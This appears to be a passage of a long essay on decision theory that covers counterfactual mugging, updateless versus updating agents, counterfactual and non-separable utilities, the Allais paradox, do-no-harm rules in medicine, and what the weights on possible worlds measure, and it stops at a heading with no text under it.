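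Fallenstein thinks pressing the button is obviously wrong, since it has no influence on whether humanity survived. One commenter disagreed, and thought anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should also press. Another replied by asking which policy one would want to choose before any of this happened. Choosing in advance to take one box gets a million dollars put in it, whereas choosing to press only changes the future in which Omega hands over the button, and the agent is harmed there. Even a committed updater should feel uneasy about trying to save humanity by hurting itself.

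An updater could count a world as ruled out only if *no* policy would lead to the observation there. All four worlds then remain possible, because each contains a button under one policy or the other, and the agent rightly doesn't press. Fallenstein considers this ad hoc, because the worlds the evidence rules out would then depend on which acts happen to be on the agent's list.

The zeros in the pseudo-Bayesian sum might describe the agent's real preferences, which Fallenstein would again accept while doubting that people have them. An agent with these preferences would be indifferent even to a version of itself that was exactly like it until five seconds ago and then didn't receive a button.

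The choice of zero affects the agent's decisions, which it should not do if the zeros are instead just a device for reproducing updating. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button, which has no other effect. The agent presses if a world containing it is worth more than zero. Subtracting 10 from the utility of every outcome normally changes no decision. Here, though, a world worth 5 becomes worth −5 while the world without the agent still counts as zero, so the agent stops pressing.

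### Outcomes already known to be impossible

Someone could also defend giving the heads world no weight without claiming anything about what the agent cares about. Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, begins by complaining that people who argue about Newcomb's problem dispute even seemingly obvious basics. He offers a principle that is meant to be hard to dispute: outcomes an agent already knows to be impossible should not affect its choice. After tails, the $10,000 seems to be such an outcome.

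The principle is attractive when applied to the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent can't see into the closed box. *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* describes a one-boxer who crosses two outcomes off the payoff table. If the predictor is perfect, nobody takes both boxes and finds the million, or takes only the closed box and finds it empty. That leaves $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

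A reply under that post borrows an example from Gary Drescher, who has written on decision theory. A person reasons that because they are rational, they cannot possibly step into the road when they see traffic coming. Traffic therefore cannot hit them, so they may as well cross. The argument is absurd because the accident is impossible only if the person decides not to cross, and that is the decision they are supposed to be making. To decide well, they have to consider outcomes that their decision will rule out.

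One could apply the principle only to outcomes that are impossible because of some fact independent of the agent's choice. How the coin landed is such a fact, so under the restricted principle the agent should still refuse Omega. But the restricted principle no longer supports taking one box, because "both boxes and the million" is ruled out by the connection between the agent's choice and the prediction.

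The version with transparent boxes is harder to classify. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that an agent who sees $1,000 in one box and a million in the other would get both sums by taking both boxes. He explains that functional decision theory instead has the agent consider what would happen if the theory recommended taking both. The predictor would then have left the large box empty, but the agent can see that it is full. So the agent leaves the $1,000 because of an outcome it can see did not happen, which seems to be a mistake under the principle. With a perfect predictor, however, only an agent that would leave the $1,000 ever sees the million. Taking both boxes and getting the million is therefore also impossible, so taking both has no possible outcome to compare with taking only the large box.

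Even in the mugging, whether an outcome is impossible depends on when one asks. The $10,000 is possible until the coin lands, as a critic of this line of argument has pointed out, so the principle has to mean "impossible at the time of the decision". An updateless agent can accept that the heads world is impossible by then and still deny that its policy should be judged from that time. The principle is a clear statement of the refuser's position, but I don't see that it gives someone who would pay a new reason to refuse.

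### Caring less without being indifferent

Replying to Fallenstein, Wei Dai asked whether there might be something between counting other worlds fully and not counting them at all. He suggested two possibilities but did not work out either. An agent might care somewhat, but less, about worlds in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer. Or its utility function might have an other-regarding part that never updates and a self-regarding part that changes as the agent makes observations.

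A single number λ can represent the reduced concern. After tails, the agent multiplies the weight of the heads world by λ and keeps the weight of the tails world the same. If λ is 1, the agent chooses updatelessly, and if λ is 0, it refuses to pay. If Omega's reward is R dollars and the coin is fair, the agent pays after tails only if λ × R is more than 100.

| Reward after heads | Worth of paying by the prior | The agent pays after tails if λ is above |
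|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,950 | 0.01 |
| $150 | $25 | 0.67 |
| $101 | $0.50 | 0.99 |

Dai used the $101 version to show that the proposal changes what an agent does. A fully updateless agent pays, while one that cares even slightly less about the heads world, or about the version of itself there, refuses.

An agent with λ = 0.5 pays in Nesov's case but refuses when the reward is $150, because half of $150 is less than $100. Before the toss, it is in neither the heads world nor the tails world, so it discounts neither. It then values a policy of paying for the $150 reward at $25, and would pay up to that much to bind itself. Its preferences before and after the toss conflict only when the reward is between $100 and $200, so the expected cost of refusing, under the prior, is never more than $50. In general, this cost stays below 50(1/λ − 1) dollars for each $100 that Omega requests, but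 it has no upper limit when λ = 0.

Even a small λ can change the agent's choice when the coin is biased. In Fallenstein's case with the fate of humanity at stake, the common result was 999 times as likely as the rare one, so an agent told of the rare result should still choose "destroy" if λ is above about 0.001. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone, who had raised the objection about agents that care only about their own world, discussed discounts of this kind under *SUDT* before Dai's reply. In this milder version, the agent also prefers good futures in other worlds but cares much less about them. Drnickbone expected such an agent to lean towards "save", with some hesitation. Given the prior weights, the agent would have to care roughly a thousand times more about its own world's future than about the other's.

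Splitting the utility function into self-regarding and impartial parts gives different answers. In the mugging, if the agent wants the money only for itself, the whole payoff belongs to the self-regarding part, and the agent refuses to pay however large the reward. If Omega would have given the $10,000 to famine relief, that money still counts in the impartial part after the coin lands tails, and the agent may well pay.

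Combining the two parts raises a problem that ordinary updating does not have. Rescaling does not change an agent's choices when it multiplies everything the agent cares about by the same number, but here it would multiply only the self-regarding part. Suppose that in Fallenstein's case the agent values humanity's future at G and its own survival at s. Without rescaling, it chooses "save" only if s is more than 998 times G. If it rescales the self-regarding part after learning of the rare result, it chooses "save" once s exceeds a threshold slightly below G. Anyone who adopts the split has to decide whether to rescale, and Dai's suggestion leaves this open.

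The split between self and others also cannot represent someone who chooses "save" only because the people who would otherwise die are the actual ones, since it puts those people in the part that never updates. A λ below 1 can represent this partiality towards the actual world.

### Mistake or change of values

An agent that would pay $25 to bind itself isn't necessarily irrational. A person who expects to become miserly might sensibly put money in a trust for their children today, and we wouldn't call either the generous or the miserly self confused. If learning the result of the toss changes what the agent values, it has the same reason to bind itself. Meacham's test of whether a rule recommends itself doesn't apply here, since he limits it to agents whose values stay the same.

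That defence is too easy, because every updateful agent could use it. A discounting agent can also lose money for certain. Suppose the reward is $150 and, before the toss, someone charges the λ = 0.5 agent $20 for a contract that binds it to pay Omega $100 after tails. After tails, the seller offers to cancel the contract for another $20. Cancelling saves the agent $100 and costs it $150 in the heads world, which it now counts as $75, so it accepts. If Omega foresees the cancellation, it pays nothing after heads. The agent ends up $20 poorer after heads and $40 poorer after tails. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. An agent that foresaw its own change of mind would not buy the contract, but it would also forgo the $25 advantage.

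The shift in weight at the toss causes the trouble. An agent that had always cared half as much about the heads world would value a policy of paying at 0.5 × 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100, or −$12.50. It would refuse to pay after tails and would never have wanted to bind itself to pay, so its plans and choices agree, even if its values seem strange.

People who discount their own future run into a similar difficulty. The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* compares the inconsistency that the theory is meant to fix with *hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter values a reward at its amount divided by the number of weeks until it arrives. They will take $100 in one week over $180 in two, since they value the first at 100 and the second at 90. A year earlier, when the delays are 53 and 54 weeks, they prefer the $180. They may then pay to bind themselves to wait, just as the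 λ = 0.5 agent pays to bind itself before the toss.

Economists usually contrast this with *exponential discounting*, which takes the same percentage off for every week of delay. As time passes, all future rewards grow in value by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Discounting the worlds one isn't in has no such consistent form. Heads and tails count equally before a fair toss, but once the coin lands tails, heads counts λ times as much as tails, so their relative weights change unless λ is 1.

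The comparison is imperfect, however. Someone who takes the $100 will still be around a week later, when the $180 would have arrived, and may regret the choice. An agent that refuses Omega after tails never reaches a time when it would have had the reward, so it can more easily insist that it now has different values.

Ordinary selfishness raises the same issue. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how an agent could come to care about itself more than others, and describes three designs. The agent's values could depend on its own perceptions, such as its pleasures and pains. They could be fixed from the start and include a detailed description of the agent. Or the agent could begin by caring about everybody and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

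Agents whose values depend on their perceptions and agents that narrow their concern as they observe both refuse Omega, and both would want to rewrite themselves. An agent with a fixed description of itself avoids this, but Dai points out that humans are not born with one. A commenter answered that a brain needs only a way of pointing to its owner, much as the same position in a file holds different data on different computers. That explains how selfishness could arise without a description, but two copies of one person would then point to different people.

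The discussion under Dai's post uses copying to show why this matters. Someone is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, an egoist wants that copy to choose the two units, because both copies will be continuations of the egoist. Afterwards, the copy takes the one unit for itself. Both copies exist, so the conflict doesn't depend on any special feature of non-actual worlds. In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) studies choices by agents that are unsure which of several people they are, and likewise finds that the best choice depends on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

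An agent that notices its values shifting in this way can freeze them so that later observations don't change them. Dai thinks a human might instead regard the earlier shifts as mistakes and go back to the values they held before. If the coin has landed tails, an agent that freezes its values won't pay, but one that goes back to its values from before the toss will. But there is no obvious point at which to stop going back, and an agent of the narrowing kind that returns to its values from before its first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai also considers that people might keep a decision theory that looks irrational because they value having one that isn't too alien to them.

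A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* connects the two disputes. The commenter argues that agents able to rewrite themselves would mostly have stopped updating long ago, which is odd if updating is correct. Perhaps updating is correct only for agents whose values refer to themselves and their own position, as many people's values seem to. The commenter then asks whether it is correct to have such values. If it is, that would be odd too, because few of the agents that ever exist would have them.

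## Counting unrealised outcomes in the utility function

After tails, an agent could give the heads world no weight and still care about what would have happened there. The $100 it keeps by refusing Omega might be worth less to it because it knows that a refuser would have got nothing after heads. The heads world then matters only by changing how good the actual outcome is. A *counterfactual utility* is a utility function whose value depends on what would have happened as well as on what did.

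An agent whose utility function counts unrealised outcomes can update on tails and still pay. Suppose it would give up $150 to make it true that heads would have brought it $10,000, and it treats its choice as settling what Omega predicted. Paying then costs it $100 and gets it something it values at $150. But counting unrealised outcomes can also give an agent one more reason to refuse. Someone prone to regret would feel worse about losing the toss if heads would have brought them a fortune.

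### Separability

Standard expected utility theory cannot accommodate either agent because it assumes *separability*, meaning that the value of what happens in one state (one way the uncertain facts could turn out) does not depend on what would have happened in another. When two options give the same result in some state, a separable agent can ignore that state in comparing them.

In 1952, the economist Paul Samuelson gave a well-known defence of valuing each outcome independently of what could have happened instead. Suppose prize A is at least as good as prize B, and prize C is at least as good as prize D. Then a coin toss that gives A on heads and C on tails should be at least as good as one that gives B on heads and D on tails. Samuelson argued that only one side can come up, so the comparison on one side should not be "contaminated" by the comparison on the other.

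*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) presents Peter Diamond's 1967 objection, which concerns fairness, as a choice about a kidney. A hospital has only one kidney, and Ann and Bob need it equally and have equal claims to it. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to either of them. No expected utility function over who gets the kidney can represent this preference, because the value of the toss would be 0.5 × u(Ann) + 0.5 × u(Bob), and an average of two numbers is never higher than both of them.

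Samuelson conflates two ideas that Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish. *Ethical actualism* is the view that only what actually happens matters. *Separability* is the view that the value of an outcome in one state doesn't depend on the outcomes in other states. Someone could reject actualism and keep separability. After the coin has landed heads, they might still think it better if Bob would have got the kidney on tails, and better by the same amount whoever gets it on heads. An updateless agent is like this, because it still values the heads world after seeing tails, but it values each world separately and adds up the results. Diamond's preference violates separability, because how good it is that Bob has the kidney depends on whether Ann had a chance of getting it.

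### The mother who will not toss again

In Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it to either. This preference raises a problem once she has tossed the coin and one child has won. The loser asks for another toss, pointing out that a moment ago the mother preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to the other child, and she now has those same two options.

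Machina's mother refuses to toss again because the loser had a chance to win. She knows that chance has passed, but because the loser had it, giving the treat to the winner is fair. If she ignored the toss she has already made, the loser would be right to ask for another, and she would have to toss again after every result.

Her preference for tossing comes from her utility function. Keeping the prior weights would not explain her behaviour by itself. If she scored each branch only by which child gets the treat, and then took the weighted average, tossing would score the same as handing the treat over, and she would have no reason to toss.

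Critics of non-separable preferences often argue that people with such preferences will abandon their plans, and that others can exploit this to take their money. In a passage reproduced in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina replies that such arguments assume consequentialism, which here means that an agent at any point in a decision ignores how it got there. That is separability applied over time, so the critics assume what the mother denies. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the related point that if someone's attitude to a risky prospect is part of what they ultimately want, and not just a guide to getting good outcomes, then the outcomes alone cannot show that their later choices are irrational.

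This defence works only for an agent that can say, as the mother can, which past event matters and why. Otherwise, an agent could make any sequence of choices look consistent by appealing to its history whenever that was convenient.

### Putting what would have happened into the outcome

John Broome, a philosopher who defends separability, suggests describing outcomes more finely. "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Bob gets the kidney because the hospital picked him", and the two can have different values without breaking any rule. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this doesn't explain what about the toss makes the outcome fair, and that if one may relabel outcomes freely, any choice can count as rational.

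Their alternative starts from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average value of the worlds where it is true, weighted by each world's probability given the proposition. They replace single worlds with lists. Each list has a world that might be actual, followed by the world that would have been actual under each of several suppositions, such as "the coin landed tails". The agent assigns a probability and a utility to every list, and Jeffrey's averaging rule still applies.

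The kidney case then needs only one inequality. Let H be heads, and compare two propositions that are both about an actual world in which the coin landed heads and Bob got the kidney:

$$\text{Des}(H,\ \text{Bob};\ \text{Bob on tails}) < \text{Des}(H,\ \text{Bob};\ \text{Ann on tails})$$

Suppose the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1, and the same holds with Ann and Bob exchanged. Then tossing the coin is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, while giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 0.

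The same device covers the puzzle Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version Bradley and Stefánsson use, someone draws one of 100 tickets and faces two separate choices.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: gamble | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| First choice: sure thing | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Second choice: gamble | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| Second choice: safer option | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

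People tend to take the sure thing in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so a separable agent ignores it. Without that column the two choices are identical, so the agent should gamble in both or in neither. Bradley and Stefánsson explain the usual pattern by saying that winning nothing is worse when one could have had £2,400 for certain. In the second choice, someone who wins nothing would probably have won nothing with the other option too.

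Fairness and regret are less alike than this common treatment suggests. Regret is a feeling that someone has in the actual world. A full enough description of that world would include it, so an actualist could count it without caring about other worlds. Diamond's kidney case doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Even if the patient who goes without a kidney died before learning how the hospital decided, it would still seem better for the hospital to have tossed a coin. Diamond's case is therefore harder than regret to reconcile with the view that only the actual world matters.

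The preference for the toss is also harder to explain for some of the other theories that try to accommodate the Allais choices. Lara Buchak explains these choices by giving people an attitude to risk alongside their probabilities and utilities. But as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, her theory implies that a lottery can never be better than its best prize, and someone who prefers the toss believes that it can.

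Bradley and Stefánsson also argue against expected utility theory directly. They prove that, under a common assumption about counterfactuals, an agent's desirabilities take the expected utility form only if the agent treats what actually happens as probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. Rational people often don't treat the two as independent. If I know that exactly one of two boxes holds a prize, and the one I open is empty, I should conclude that I would have found the prize in the other. Bradley and Stefánsson infer that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility.

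A defender of the standard theory can reply that it was meant only for outcomes described in every respect that matters, whereas their proof also applies it to coarser descriptions. They accept that this restriction narrows their result but deny that it eliminates it. Their theory is admittedly incomplete in the kidney case, because it represents the value of having had a chance but does not explain why a chance that came to nothing should have moral value.

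### Utility over all the potential outcomes

Statisticians have encountered the same question in medicine. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously may think that killing a patient with a new drug is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. To apply this view, the doctor has to consider what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, write the utility as ũ(d; y₀, y₁). Here d is the decision, 0 for the standard treatment and 1 for the new drug. The *potential outcomes* y₀ and y₁ are what would happen to the patient under each treatment, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Only one of them ever comes about. A standard utility uses just that one, while ũ can use both. The value of a decision is the average

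$$V(d) = \sum_{y_0,\,y_1} \tilde u(d;\,y_0,y_1)\,P(y_0,y_1)$$

where P(y₀, y₁) is the share of patients with that pair of potential outcomes.

Critics had objected that preferences of this kind are incoherent, in the sense that they break the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, it likes p at least as much as r (transitivity). If it prefers p to q, it still prefers p when someone mixes each with the same third lottery in the same proportion (independence). If it ranks q strictly between p and r, it prefers some mixtures of p and r to q, and prefers q to others (continuity). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some utility function.

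Koch and colleagues apply this theorem to a larger set of prizes. Instead of "the patient survives", a prize is a whole triple (d, y₀, y₁), such as "the patient got the drug, survived, and would have died without it". Once the triples are the prizes, ũ is an ordinary utility function over them, and its expected value satisfies the axioms for the usual reasons. Expected values are numbers, so they can't go round in a circle. For independence, mix p and q each with r, giving r the share 1 − α:

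$$V(\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r)-V(\alpha q+(1-\alpha)r)=\alpha\,[V(p)-V(q)]$$

The part from r cancels, and the sign of the difference stays the same.

If someone looks only at realised outcomes, "survived, and would have died otherwise" and "survived, and would have survived anyway" count as the same prize, although ũ may give them different values. Two treatments with identical survival rates can therefore differ in value, and mixing each with "the same" third lottery may in fact mix them with different things. An observer who records only survival will see what look like violations. Adding a fifth axiom, that the agent is indifferent to outcomes that didn't occur, gives standard utilities as a special case.

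This answers the charge of incoherence, but the proof works for *any* function ũ, including one that gives extra value to a death if the patient would also have died under the other treatment, so coherence is easy to achieve. Broome's finer descriptions had the same weakness. The axioms also require the agent to compare options that nobody has to choose between, such as giving the drug in one population and withholding it in another where the potential outcomes are distributed differently. Whether a particular ũ is sensible has to be argued case by case.

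### Russian roulette and bail

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives a case where a do-no-harm utility looks absurd. Someone who has to play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying can switch to a gun with a 1-in-7 chance. They obviously should. But suppose a death the switch causes counts −1, a life it saves counts +0.5, and everything else counts 0. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the possibilities are as follows.

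| With the 1-in-6 gun | With the 1-in-7 gun | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

Switching guns saves a life with probability 6/42, which counts for only 3/42, and causes a death with probability 5/42. The total is 3/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule it is better to keep the more dangerous gun.

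Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a bail decision. A judge must decide whether to release an arrestee or set cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. If 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest when released and 6/7 would under bail, then on the same independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of arrestees and causes one for about 12%. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could well choose release, even though bail has the lower rearrest rate.

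The example shows that the recommendation isn't always absurd, but it doesn't show that the judge needs a counterfactual utility. A judge who dislikes coercion could subtract a fixed penalty for every use of bail, whatever would have happened otherwise. Bail improves the rate by 1/42, so any penalty above 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest leads to release. Koch and colleagues mention a standard utility of this form, though for a different purpose.

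Both examples also lean heavily on independence. Let k be the probability that a player would live with the old gun and die with the new one. The survival rates then fix the probability that the new gun saves them at k + 1/42, and the value of switching is

$$\tfrac12\left(k+\tfrac1{42}\right)-k=\tfrac1{84}-\tfrac{k}{2}$$

Let k be the probability that the player would die with the new gun but survive with the old one. Switching to the new gun has positive value if k is below 1/42 and negative value if k is above it. If everyone who would die with the new gun would also have died with the old one, k is 0 and the player should switch. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, k is 5/42 and the player should keep the old gun. An ordinary trial comparing two medical treatments can't reveal the corresponding k, because no patient gets both treatments.

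Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy is to stop treating survival as a fixed fact about each player. The cylinder lands at random, so no player is bound to die with the 1-in-7 gun. They calculate each player's chance of survival with each gun, and only then apply the asymmetry. Switching raises everyone's chance from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain of 1/42, which the asymmetry halves to 1/84.

Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the original calculation for cases where people really do differ. Suppose one antidote to a deadly snakebite fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a newer one fails for the 1/7 with another, unrelated condition. The arithmetic is the same, but switching antidotes would kill a definite group of people whom the old one would have saved. Reluctance to switch is at least understandable. But the line between the cases isn't sharp. Suppose a company will lose every customer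 whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but can choose to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. The lost customers are a definite group, but nothing relevant distinguishes them from the others. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that the right way to handle such cases depends on why someone wanted the asymmetry.

Koch and colleagues object that a table of values for life and death doesn't determine how to value intermediate chances. One way of extending the roulette table to chances favours the safer gun, while another, which gives every certain outcome the same value as the first, yields −1/21 again. Some extensions also break the independence axiom, even when the prizes are whole triples. Under one of them, a drug that saves 40% of a population and kills the other 60% is no better than one that kills everyone.

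One class of counterfactual utilities avoids the problem of the unknown k. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), Koch and Imai prove that data can determine the expected value in every population only if ũ is *additive*, meaning it is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. An agent with an additive utility cares about what would have happened, but not about how the potential outcomes are combined in the same person. With only two options, an additive utility always leads to the same choices as some standard one. So the doctor choosing between two drugs can't have a do-no-harm rule that both depends on who would have lived and can be settled by trial data. With three or more options, additive utilities can lead to choices that no standard utility would.

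Some critics doubt that doctors need counterfactual reasoning. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl described a case in which only counterfactual reasoning seemed to detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that they used some non-experimental data in the counterfactual analysis but left it out of the rival approach, which looks only at average results. With the same information and Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether there is harm.

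### Preferences that go round in a circle

A further objection involves a third treatment. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
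| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

A doctor compares treatments in pairs and switches whenever at least as many patients would do better as would do worse. Between half and two-thirds of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and between half and two-thirds would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. These figures are ranges because the joint distribution of the potential outcomes is unknown. The doctor therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Comparing averages avoids this cycle, since all three treatments have a mean rank of 3.5.

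Koch and colleagues answer that the doctor's preferences are circular only if we look at the realised outcomes alone. Once the alternatives are part of the outcome, "strong antibiotics, when the alternative was nothing" and "strong antibiotics, when the alternative was weak ones" are different prizes, and the doctor's preferences between the full prizes are transitive. This is correct, but it would do little to reassure a doctor who has followed the rule from one trial to the next and left patients worse off by the rule's own standard.

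Their practical advice is better. When all three treatments are available, the doctor should compare them together, using a utility function that depends on all three potential outcomes. Each treatment then gets a single number, so the ranking can't be circular. For example, one could score a treatment by how many of the other two it beats for a given patient. If the potential outcomes are independent, giving no treatment scores about 1.11 on average, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89.

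The winner is the only option under which anyone dies within the year. It wins because the score counts how often one result beats another and ignores by how much, a fault that Sawant and Stensrud also find in counterfactual harm. Circular rankings play no part in this. Comparing all the options at once has another drawback, because whether one treatment ranks above another can then depend on what a third would have done. Koch and colleagues accept that a counterfactual utility can have this result, but those who think an irrelevant third option should never matter will object.

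### What people choose

Psychologists and economists have looked for such preferences in people's choices. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported two experiments that Koch and colleagues reanalyse. In the first, people chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and most took the certain $3,000. In the second, they chose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and most took the chance of $4,000. If $0 has utility 0, the majority choice in the first experiment requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8 × u(4,000). The majority choice in the second requires it to be less, so no utility function over money can fit both.

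*Regret theory* explains the pattern by supposing that people compare what they get with what the other option would have given them. In a version by David Bell, the value of a result is the money received plus f(r), where r is how much more it is than the other option would have paid, and

$$f(r)=1-e^{-\lambda r}$$

Falling short causes more displeasure than coming out ahead by the same amount causes pleasure. Koch and colleagues report that this asymmetry fits both majorities if the lotteries are independent and λ is at least 0.003. The values at λ = 0.003 are as follows.

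| Option | Average money | Value with regret |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | −820 |

The order is right in both pairs, but the sizes are hard to believe. Getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000 counts as badly as losing about $163,000. This agent would rather lose $23,000 outright than take a 25% chance of $3,000 with the other lottery on offer. A less steep function might do better, but these results are a reason not to treat a fit to two majority choices as a measurement of how much people regret.

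Regret theory also predicts circles like the doctor's, and experimenters have found them, but it is less clear that regret causes them. Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, argues that *event-splitting* explains better than regret does why the circles appear and disappear with small changes in how a problem is presented. People seem to give a prize more weight when it is listed under two separate events than when it is listed once with the same total chance. Random error may also contribute to the Allais pattern. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* notes that people are more likely to make errors in the second experiment, where the two options differ little in expected utility, than in the first, where they differ a lot.

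Adding an earlier stage turns Kahneman and Tversky's two choices into a question about time. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the game ends at once with nothing, and a 25% chance of going on to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Planning to take the certain money gives a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of $4,000, which are the options in the second experiment. So a person who makes both majority choices must be distinguishing between things that standard theory treats as the same. They might choose differently because of a risk they have already survived, choose differently before the first stage than after it, or see a two-stage plan as different from the simple lottery with the same odds.

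Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, ran an experiment to find out where the difference arises. They tested four principles of dynamic choice that together rule the pattern out, using real money and a design that assumed none of them. Their participants violated *timing independence*, the principle that people make the same choice whether they choose before or after an earlier risk has resolved. *When Allais meets Ulysses* gave each participant several versions of such problems and found that the size of the probabilities strongly affects whether people treat a two-stage lottery like its one-stage equivalent.

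The agent that would sign a contract to pay Omega and the one that refuses after tails differ in whether they choose before or after the coin toss. But the experiment leaves out the feature that makes the mugging hard, which is that a choice in one branch affects the payoff in the other. When the game ends at the first stage, the player gets nothing, whatever they would have chosen at the second. People who choose differently after surviving a risk may be responding to relief, or to how close the money now seems. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, mention such effects of mood on risk-taking as one reason to doubt that people ignore events that can no longer happen. Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* also seem to take different risks after good luck than after bad, but the comparison is inconclusive because they rarely face the same decision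 with different histories.

None of this settles how anyone ought to choose. Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility assumes separability, thought that the Allais choices reveal an error of judgement, and a majority can make an error. But experiments can test the explanations used to defend the choices. If people take the certain $3,000 because they would regret missing it, the preference should weaken when they know they will never learn what the other option would have paid. If they are making a mistake, many should change their answers after seeing the ticket table with its identical last column. If someone sees the table and still wants the sure thing, Savage's followers have to explain why, but this doesn't prove them wrong. Such findings matter even less to the cases of the mother and the hospital, because whether a losing child or a dying patient was owed a chance is a moral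 question.

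## Where the weights come from: probability, reality or care

An agent whose utility function covers what would have happened still needs weights to average over worlds. A doctor can estimate them from medical data, and in the mugging they come from a fair coin. Most worlds have no such source of weights. How much weight an agent should give to a world with different laws of physics, or to one where the familiar laws hold until next June and then stop, depends partly on what a weight is supposed to measure.

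### What a weight might measure

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai gives four readings of the weights and finds a problem with each. On the usual reading, only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary for one world to be real and the others not. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would also have to be very lucky to be alive. And we know nothing about the process that determines which world is real, so we have no basis for choosing the starting weights.

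Suppose instead that every possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. Dai notes that these weights can't all be equal, for reasons given below, even though an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another.

Worlds might also be real to different degrees, and a world's weight would then measure how real it is. People sometimes call this quantity "reality fluid". It seems arbitrary that some worlds should have more of it than others, and again we know nothing about what determines how much each world has.

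Finally, every world might be real, and a world's weight might be how much the agent cares about it. These weights are arbitrary too, but Dai thinks this may be less of a problem because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also mentions a gloomier view, that this adds another hard problem to those already classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

The readings have different implications for the mugging.

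| What the weight measures | Is the heads world real? | Its weight after the agent sees tails |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about which world is real | No | Falls to zero |
| Belief about which real world the agent is in | Yes | Falls to zero |
| How real the world is | Yes, to some degree | Stays the same |
| How much the agent cares about the world | Yes | Stays the same unless the agent's values change |

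If the weights are beliefs, someone who wants the agent to pay Omega faces the question people put to Meacham: why should the agent act on beliefs it no longer holds? If the weights measure reality or care, paying is easier to defend, because seeing tails tells the agent which world it is in and gives it no obvious reason to change the weights. But in Dai's list, both of these readings assume that the heads world is real, and someone who refuses to pay can deny that.

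Dai leans towards care, mainly because arbitrary weights are least of a problem on that reading. The weights an agent starts with, before it has observed anything, are supposed to represent total ignorance. Yet any particular set of weights contains information that anyone could work out by looking at it. One might answer that evolution has built useful information into our genes, so we never start from ignorance. Dai replies that we can trust what evolution gave us only if evolution works roughly like updating, in which case it too must have had a prior. The care reading also fits updateless choice, which Dai favours on other grounds.

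### Bets reveal only a product

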